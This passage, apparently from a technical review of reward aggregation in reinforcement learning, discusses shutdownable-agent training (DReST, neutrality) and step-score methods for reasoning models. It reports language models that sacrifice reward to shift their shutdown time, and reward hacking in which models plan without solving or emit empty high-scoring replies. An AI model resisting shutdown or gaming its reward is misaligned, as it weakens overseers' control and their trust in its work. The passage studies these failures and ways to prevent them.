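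Lacking a preference in this sense is different from finding two things equally good. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No single numerical scale can represent these choices, because if pistachio had the same score as both kinds of mint, the two mints would tie.

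Such preferences seem to make an agent exploitable. A person holding mint with chips might swap it for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for plain mint, which is worse than what they started with. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past options influence a choice in this way, but an engineer only needs the agent to be able to do it.

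In the shutdown test as it stands, an agent that chose at random whether to allow shutdown would be dangerous. The run lasts one step if the agent leaves the switch alone and ten steps if it disables the switch. The agent has no preference between these options however large c is, so it might disable the switch half the time. Thornley and colleagues answer that an agent at work in the world never chooses between two certain run lengths, because every option leaves some chance of either length.

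Suppose the switch fails 1% of the time, and so do attempts to disable it. A summing agent with ten steps would give up any amount of reward c below 8.82 to try to disable the switch. But at any given run length, the agent ends up with c less if it tried. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, an agent without preferences about length will leave the switch alone in cases like this, however small c is. Such an agent never gives up reward to move probability from one length to another, a property Thornley calls neutrality.

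One of those conditions is central to the argument. An agent that lacks a preference between two outcomes must prefer not to give anything up to change their probabilities. Violating this condition would be like deciding to settle a question with a coin toss and then paying someone to bias the coin. Thornley and colleagues expect training to remove such wasteful habits from capable agents, but they call their argument somewhat speculative. The argument also covers only resistance that requires the agent to give something up, so neutrality wouldn't rule out disabling the switch if the agent could do it without sacrificing anything.

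Training the agent to prefer short runs, which might seem simpler, could give it a reason to misbehave, since misbehaving is one way to get people to shut it down.

### Rewarding a mix of lengths

Ordinary training rarely produces random choices, because a Markov decision process always has an optimal policy without any randomness. Thornley and colleagues get around this by grouping runs and hiding from the agent which run of the group it is in. They call their reward DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". In the i-th run of a group, an agent that collects coins worth v receives

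λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × v/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is how many times the agent has already chosen this run length within the group, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of this length. The more often the agent has chosen a length, the less it receives for choosing that length again.

In the main example, a run on a small grid lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses a button. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Ignoring the ordinary discount within a run, dividing by m gives a reward of 1 for either coin, so the larger coin gives no reason to prefer the long run. Taking the coin worth 1 in a short run would halve the reward.

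Let λ be 0.9. In the first run, both lengths have a factor of 1. In the second, repeating the first length gives 0.9^(1/2), about 0.95, and changing to the other gives 0.9^(−1/2), about 1.05. Alternating would therefore earn more, but the agent can't observe whether it is in the first run or the second. If it chooses the long run with probability p, it chooses the same length twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest when p is 1/2. Over a group of 64 runs, always choosing the same length gives a total of about 19, while tossing a fair coin each time gives about 67 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy always chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible at each.

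The measure of mixing is entropy, which for two lengths is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose. After 131,072 runs, ten agents trained with DReST averaged 0.99 for mixing and 0.90 for usefulness, compared with 0.20 and 0.94 for ten agents trained on the value of the coins.

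Designers may not know m outside a small grid, so Thornley and colleagues also trained agents without dividing by it. The entropy stayed above 0.5 even when the best coin at one length was worth ten times the best coin at the other. An entropy of 0.5 is a loose standard, since an agent that chooses one length 89% of the time still reaches it. However, they argue that even a biased mix should lead to neutrality.

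### From grids to language models

Those agents used a table of actions and were tested on the same grid they trained on. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. With two standard algorithms, DReST agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for mixing, while agents with an ordinary reward scored 0. The DReST agents were also more useful on the new grids, which surprised the researchers. They scored 0.74 for usefulness with both algorithms, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so the randomness may have kept the DReST agents from fitting those grids too closely.

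Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned language models, but later found that the order of the options had partly caused some of their first results. The October 2026 revision of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* replaces those results with tests on four larger models. In training, each model read descriptions of tasks and chose when it would shut down and how good its work would be. On new tasks, the DReST models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for mixing and almost always chose the better work. Models with ordinary fine-tuning scored at most 0.06 for mixing.

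A harder test measured whether the models would give up points to change when they shut down, a kind of choice they hadn't seen in training. In one example, a model has a 65% chance of shutting down early, with work worth 3 points, and a 35% chance of shutting down late, with work worth 9. It can write a script that raises the chance of the late shutdown to 75%, but its work would then be worth only 1 point if it shuts down early or 7 if it shuts down late. Writing the script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would decline because it loses 2 points at either length. The table shows how often the models gave up points, including on a second set of questions where doing so raised the expected score by less.

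| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | DReST | Ordinary, small gain | DReST, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The training moved every model in the predicted direction. Added randomness can't explain the whole change, because randomness alone would pull the rates towards 50% but not below it. The models also took the action at least 94% of the time when it improved their work at one or both lengths. But on the main test, all four still accepted a loss in about two thirds of cases or more. They did so less often when the gain was small, whereas a neutral agent would ignore the size of the gain, so they were still weighing the expected score. The shutdowns in the questions were also imaginary, and the models' answers may not predict how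 an agent behaves when it faces a real one.

Thorstad objects to the goal itself, because a neutral agent does its best at each length but ignores its power to change the length. A tax dodger makes the same mistake if he reasons that he will be better off not having paid whether or not he goes to jail, since paying affects his chance of going to jail. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 1,000. An agent that chooses each equally often collects 500.5 coins on average, about half of what it could have had, and still gets the maximum score for usefulness. With ten possible lengths, of which only one offers much, it would lose about nine tenths of what it could have had.

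Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure departs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They suggest using DReST to train an agent in settings where it can choose its run length, hoping that once deployed it will treat the length as outside its control and pursue its goals as well as it can. They haven't yet tested how much such an agent achieves overall. It should achieve only slightly less if people supply its power and decide how long it runs, but the loss should be larger if it has to look after itself. For example, if a flat battery ended the run, a neutral version of the can-collecting robot wouldn't give up a single can to recharge.

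Neutrality also doesn't determine how the agent's successors will behave. If building a successor looked worthwhile at every run length, the agent would build it. Exact copies would be neutral too, and the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide them in order to run longer, so people would have a better chance of noticing them.

### What each design gives up

Suppose an agent can do routine work for a reward of 1 per step, or work on a cure that yields nothing until step 50 and then 1,000. With a 10-step timer, it does the routine work and earns 10. A 50-step timer makes the cure possible, but also gives the agent a reason to give up almost 1,000 in reward to avoid being shut down early. Timers therefore suit jobs that are short anyway, because they prevent little useful work there.

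Under one-step training, the agent works on the cure if the overseer rates each step of that work more than 1 point above the routine. The length of the run doesn't limit the agent, which can pursue the cure for years if someone can see that the work is going well. If the cure depends on an approach that looks pointless to every expert, the agent sticks to the routine.

A neutral agent could find that approach by itself, since nobody has to approve its plan. Suppose its run will last either 10 or 50 steps, and it learns which before choosing its work. It then earns the most possible in each case, which is 10 for the 10-step run and 1,000 for the 50-step run. But it would refuse to give up 1 unit of reward to raise the chance of the longer run from 10% to 90%, although doing so would raise its expected total by about 791. An operator who wants the cure can give the agent the 50 steps.

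## Separating the effect of the aggregation from the effect of the reward

In the gambling test, an agent that maximises its largest reward takes the risky plan, and an agent that sums its rewards takes the steady one. But a designer could also get the risky choice from a summing agent by giving it different rewards, because any rule that scores a list of rewards can take the form of a sum. The test therefore doesn't establish that the maximum is responsible for the gambling.

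### Paying only for improvements

Suppose an agent receives rewards of 3, 1, 5 and 2, with a maximum of 5. A designer who wants a sum can track the best reward so far, starting at 0, and give the agent only the amount by which each reward exceeds it. The new rewards are then 3, 0, 2 and 0, which add up to 5.

Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*, show that this works for any aggregation f. At each step, the agent receives the change that the new reward makes to its score:

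f(r₁, …, rₜ) − f(r₁, …, rₜ₋₁).

When the agent adds up these payments, every intermediate score cancels, leaving only the final one. In the table, the first payment equals the full first reward.

| Aggregation | What the agent has to remember | Payments for 3, 1, 5, 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Nothing | 3, 1, 5, 2 | 11 |
| Maximum | Its best reward so far | 3, 0, 2, 0 | 5 |
| Minimum | Its worst reward so far | 3, −2, 0, 0 | 1 |
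| Mean | How many rewards it has had, and their sum | 3, −1, 1, −0.25 | 2.75 |

With payments for the maximum, the steady plan in the gambling test gives 4, 0, 0, and the risky plan gives either 9, 0, 0 or 0, 0, 0. A summing agent now takes the risky plan because its total averages 4.5, compared with 4 for the steady plan.

Adding zero payments after shutdown doesn't change the total, so it has the same effect as ending the original list of rewards at shutdown. A designer who wants that list to continue with zeros has to calculate the payments for those zeros too.

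If the agent discounts the payments, they no longer add up to the right score. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about a similar reward. At γ = 0.9, payments of 3, 0, 2 and 0 are worth 3 + 2 × 0.81 = 4.62 instead of 5. Discounting therefore gives the agent a reason to set its record early, which the plain maximum does not. Paying the whole score at the end avoids this if every run has the same length, but the agent then gets no feedback during the run.

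### What the agent has to remember

The payments depend on the record, so the state has to include the record. Suppose the can-collecting robot can pick up between 0 and 10 cans at each step. There are then 11 possible records, so its two charge levels become 22 states. The mean requires far more states, because the robot has to track both the number of steps and the total number of cans. Over 100 steps, there are about 50,000 possible pairs of these numbers for each charge level.

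A designer can always store the complete list of rewards, but that list grows with every step. Tang and colleagues note that some scores, such as the median, cannot be computed exactly from a summary of fixed size.

The agent needs this memory. An agent that maximises its largest reward does best with the wild coin from the earlier example if it has a record of 6, and with the mild coin if it has no record. Attaching new rewards to the two coins couldn't replace the memory, because an agent that sums those rewards would prefer the same coin in both cases, or find the two equally good.

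Bowling and colleagues prove exactly which preferences a reward can express without this extra memory. They begin with the standard conditions under which an agent prefers whichever uncertain history has the higher expected value of some score u. These conditions alone make the reward hypothesis true, but only trivially, because the reward for each new event is the change it makes to the score of the whole history. Calculating that change may require remembering the whole history.

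For the reward to depend only on the latest event, preferences must also meet the condition described earlier, that each event scales the preferences about what follows it by a fixed γ. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all the conditions if and only if the score has the form

u(event followed by h) = r(event) + γ(event) · u(h).

The maximum doesn't have this form. Take an event that gives a reward of 6, and put it in front of histories with a single reward:

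| Two histories | Difference between their maxima | Difference after adding a 6 in front | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 and 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

No single γ fits all three rows, so no reward that depends only on the latest event can represent these preferences. The same argument applies to the minimum, with the rows reversed. Pitis's agent with two discount factors needed a reward that depends on history for a related reason.

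When preferences satisfy the theorem's conditions, they determine the rewards up to a common scale, and they determine the discount factor γ wherever it can make a difference. For a given description of events, a designer therefore can't represent the same preferences by changing γ and adjusting the rewards to compensate.

### Gambler or optimist?

Rewarding improvements works for rules that score each list and then average the scores over chance. A risk measure such as CVaR, the mean of the worst fraction of returns, doesn't average in this way. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026) show in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* that such a measure can often be represented by changing the probabilities instead of the reward.

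The worst three quarters of outcomes in the earlier bet on 26 or 0 average about 8.7. Raising the probability of 0 from one half to two thirds gives the same number with an ordinary average. But the designer has to know the returns to make this change, because they determine which outcome is the bad one.

Even an agent that maximises a plain expected return can be described in more than one way. Rosas and colleagues give a recipe that changes the agent's probabilities and returns without changing any of its choices. One version multiplies the probability of each outcome by 1 plus the outcome's return, rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, and divides each return by 1 plus that return.

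In the gambling test, an agent that maximises its largest reward chooses between a certain reward of 4 and an even chance of 9 or 0. The recipe changes the 4 to 0.8, which is still certain. It changes the 9 to 0.9 and raises its probability from 1/2 to 10/11, so the risky plan is worth about 0.82. The new agent also takes the risky plan, but it looks like an optimist who gets little extra satisfaction from large rewards, and someone who saw only its choices couldn't tell which description was right.

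An agent's choices alone can't show that its aggregation rule made it gamble. We also have to show that a different rule would have made a different policy optimal with the same states, probabilities and rewards. In the test, the maximum leads to gambling in this sense.

The comparison is most useful when the rewards mean something apart from the rule. For example, we can determine how many cans a robot picks up in one step, a car's distance from a wall, or the predicted strength of a drug without knowing any earlier values. A reward for beating the previous record, however, already includes the maximum. If a designer adjusted the rewards until the agent behaved well, the question of whether the reward or the rule is responsible may have no useful answer.

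### Starting value, update and final step

Tang and colleagues designed a method for making such comparisons in practice. It describes an aggregation by a starting value, an update and a final step. To find the mean of 3, 1 and 5, it starts with a count and a total of 0 and works backwards through the list. The count and total become 1 and 5, then 2 and 6, then 3 and 9. The final step divides the total by the count, which gives 3. For the maximum, the starting value is minus infinity, the update keeps the larger of the current value and the next number, and the final step changes nothing.

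Standard learning algorithms estimate the sum of future rewards from each state. The modified algorithms instead estimate the quantities used to compute the aggregate, such as a count and a total, without changing the states or the rewards.

However, these estimates concern only the future, so the agent may lack the memory that an optimal choice requires. With the mean, this can happen even when nothing is random. Suppose an agent has just received 0 and can now collect either a single 4 or three rewards of 3. It prefers the 4, because the mean of its future rewards is then 4 instead of 3. But over the whole run, the single 4 gives a mean of 2 and the three 3s give 2.25. When outcomes are random, it also matters whether expectations are taken before or after aggregating. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that one of their algorithms aggregates expected rewards instead of maximising the expected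 aggregate.

The simplest experiment used a 3-by-4 grid. The agent started in one corner and had to reach the opposite one. Each move brought a small negative reward that depended on the square, and reaching the goal brought a positive one. With the discounted maximum, the agent ignored the penalties and favoured short routes, since only the discounted reward at the goal mattered. With the minimum, the agent behaved in a way the researchers call risk-averse, though in a grid without chance this amounts to avoiding the largest penalty. With the mean, the agent favoured routes with a high average reward per step.

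### A lander that stays in the air

The same researchers then trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft. Every agent had the same reward function, which rewarded approaching the pad, landing softly and staying upright, and penalised using fuel, hitting the ground hard and drifting away. The researchers trained each agent four times.

| Aggregation | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Discounted sum | Smooth descent with little wasted fuel |
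| Discounted maximum | Aggressive thrusting, with hard landings and failed missions |
| Minimum | Cautious descent without sudden changes in thrust |
| Discounted sum plus discounted maximum | Similar to the sum, but slightly more aggressive |
| Discounted sum minus variance | Stays in the air until the mission ends |

The variance here measures how much the rewards differ from step to step within a run, not how much the total differs between runs. Landing brings an unusually large reward and crashing an unusually large penalty, so both raise the variance.

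A simplified version of the task, which isn't from the paper, shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose landing gives 100, every other step gives 0, and there is no discounting. If the agent lands at step 50, the variance is 196 and its score is 100 − 196 = −96. If it lands at step 500, the variance is only about 20 and the score is about 80. Hovering forever scores 0. The best policy here is to land late, so an agent that never lands may also have failed to learn. The real task has other rewards along the way, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the variance penalty from a failure to learn.

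The minimum made the lander careful, but it worked badly for two simulated walking robots. The one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant get rewards for staying upright and moving forward, and penalties for effort. Under the minimum, the Hopper avoided effort by doing nothing and quickly fell over, and the Ant stayed close to the ground until it collapsed. Tang and colleagues attribute the Hopper's inaction to the effort penalty. Their scoring convention may also have contributed, because falling ends the list of rewards, and ending the list can't lower the minimum.

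Subtracting the variance also affected the Ant differently, making its walking steadier and its runs longer, although the total reward was lower than it could have been. For the lander, the unusual event was the landing. The effect of a rule therefore depends on which events the reward makes unusual.

Nägele and colleagues also trained a lander with a penalty on its highest speed during the run, and compared it with a lander penalized for its squared speed at every step. The penalty on the highest speed consistently gave a better trade-off between top speed and the other rewards. This result is less surprising because top speed was one of the two things they measured, and because the penalties differed in whether speed was squared as well as in how it was aggregated.

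Another of their experiments shows that an aggregation rule can change how fast an agent learns even if it hardly changes the goal. The task was to simplify diagrams of quantum processes, and the reward at each step was the reduction in the diagram's cost. If the cost goes from 10 to 12, then 6, then 9, the rewards are −2, 6 and −3. They sum to 1, which is the overall reduction, while their highest running total is 4, which is the largest reduction reached along the way.

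An agent that can stop at the lowest cost gets the same score under either aggregation rule. Yet the agent trained on the highest running total reached the best performance in about half as many steps. The researchers think it explored more because it was not penalized for temporary increases in cost. Agents trained under different rules can therefore differ even when their optimal policies are the same.

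### Planning a solution without solving the problem

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained language models to solve mathematics problems in several steps, using a second model to score each step. They trained the scoring model on human judgements of whether each step was correct.

In ordinary training, a step's credit is the sum of the scores from that step onwards, and steps with higher credit become more likely. In PURE, the researchers' method, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its credit, and later steps get 0. The table applies both rules to one of the researchers' examples, a nine-step response with several mistakes.

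| Part of the response | Scores | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (steps 1–3) | 0.97, 0.75, 0.99 | 2.54, 1.57, 0.82 | −0.70 each |
| Solving, up to the worst step (4–7) | 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70 | −0.17, −1.07, −0.54, −1.24 | −0.70 each |
| Remaining steps (8–9) | −0.22, −0.32 | −0.54, −0.32 | 0 each |

The sum makes the planning more likely and every part of the solution less likely, including step 4, which had a high score. As training continues, the model learns to plan without solving anything. The minimum makes the planning less likely too, because the planning led to a wrong solution. The minimum also keeps credit within the range of a single score, whereas a sum can grow with the number of steps.

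PURE is itself a way of writing the minimum as a sum. It multiplies each score rᵢ by a weight and then adds up the results:

weight of step i = e^(−rᵢ/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T)).

When T is small, almost all the weight falls on the worst step. The training used T = 0.1, so its rule only approximated the minimum. The algorithm calculates the weights after the response is complete, so the model doesn't need to track its worst score as it writes.

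The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 39.5 on five sets of problems before training. Training with the sum collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average had fallen to about 30. According to *Logs of PURE*, the team's training records, the combined step scores had risen by training step 300, while the share of correct answers was approaching zero.

With the minimum, the model's reported average was 49.3, although the five results listed for it average 48.3. Training only on whether the final answer was correct also gave 48.3. A mixed version, which kept the step scores and added verified answers for 800 of the 8,000 training problems, had the highest average, 53.3. Most of its lead over training on answers alone came from one of the five test sets, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 compared with 60. The mixed version also had the highest average on two other models, by smaller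 margins.

### When the sum works too

The training records also contain a result that limits how much of the collapse one can blame on the sum:

| Problems with a verified answer | Average with the sum | Average with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 30 at step 80, after collapse | 49.3 |
| 800 | About 30 at step 80, after collapse | 53.3 |
| 8,000 | 51.2 | 50.9 |

When every problem had a verified answer, the sum was stable and did about as well as the minimum. The collapse therefore required both the sum and a reward that came mostly from the step scores. A plan that leads to no answer can get high step scores but not the reward for a correct answer.

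The minimum also did not prevent reward hacking permanently. With step scores alone, the share of correct answers fell sharply at training step 270 while the scores kept rising, because the model had learned to give near-empty responses such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday". Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the scoring model, which reads from left to right and rates such a step highly because it has no information about whether anything follows.

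That explains why the near-empty response gets a high score, but taking the minimum probably contributed too. Adding steps never raises the minimum, so a model that has already written one harmless, high-scoring sentence gains nothing by adding a solution. Under the sum, further steps with positive scores would raise the return.

The model can also influence what counts as a step. When the researchers compared each response with the average score per step of other responses, they accidentally penalised responses with more steps, so the model learned to write its whole response as a single, very long step.

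### The same rule with another scoring model

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes summing step scores as a structural bias and PURE as the solution. Later experiments in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the choice of scoring model can matter just as much. These experiments reused PURE's code and minimum rule and changed only the source of the reward.

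One experiment compared two scoring models built from the same language model and the same set of solutions. One learned from human labels marking the first mistake in each solution, and the other learned without labels, from a language model's own estimates of where that mistake was. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the labelled version collapsed in fewer than 50 steps, while training with the unlabelled version finished without any sign of reward hacking. A smaller model in the same family showed a similar difference, though its collapse took several hundred steps. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, both scoring models eventually led to reward hacking.

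The minimum therefore doesn't guarantee stable training, even with a scoring model trained on human labels. Gadetsky and colleagues don't yet know why their unlabelled version was more robust. They also didn't repeat the comparison between the sum and the minimum, since every run with step scores used the minimum. A fuller test would combine each rule with each scoring model.

Other researchers have reduced similar failures by changing the reward. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) found that models trained on some step scores learned to repeat themselves, and that tying each step's score closely to the final outcome prevented this. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that kept gathering evidence but often delivered no result. With a fixed weight on step scores, 44.1% of its runs were cut off before they finished, compared with 0.3%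 when only the outcome counted. Reducing that weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem, and the agent still reasoned at length and checked its work.
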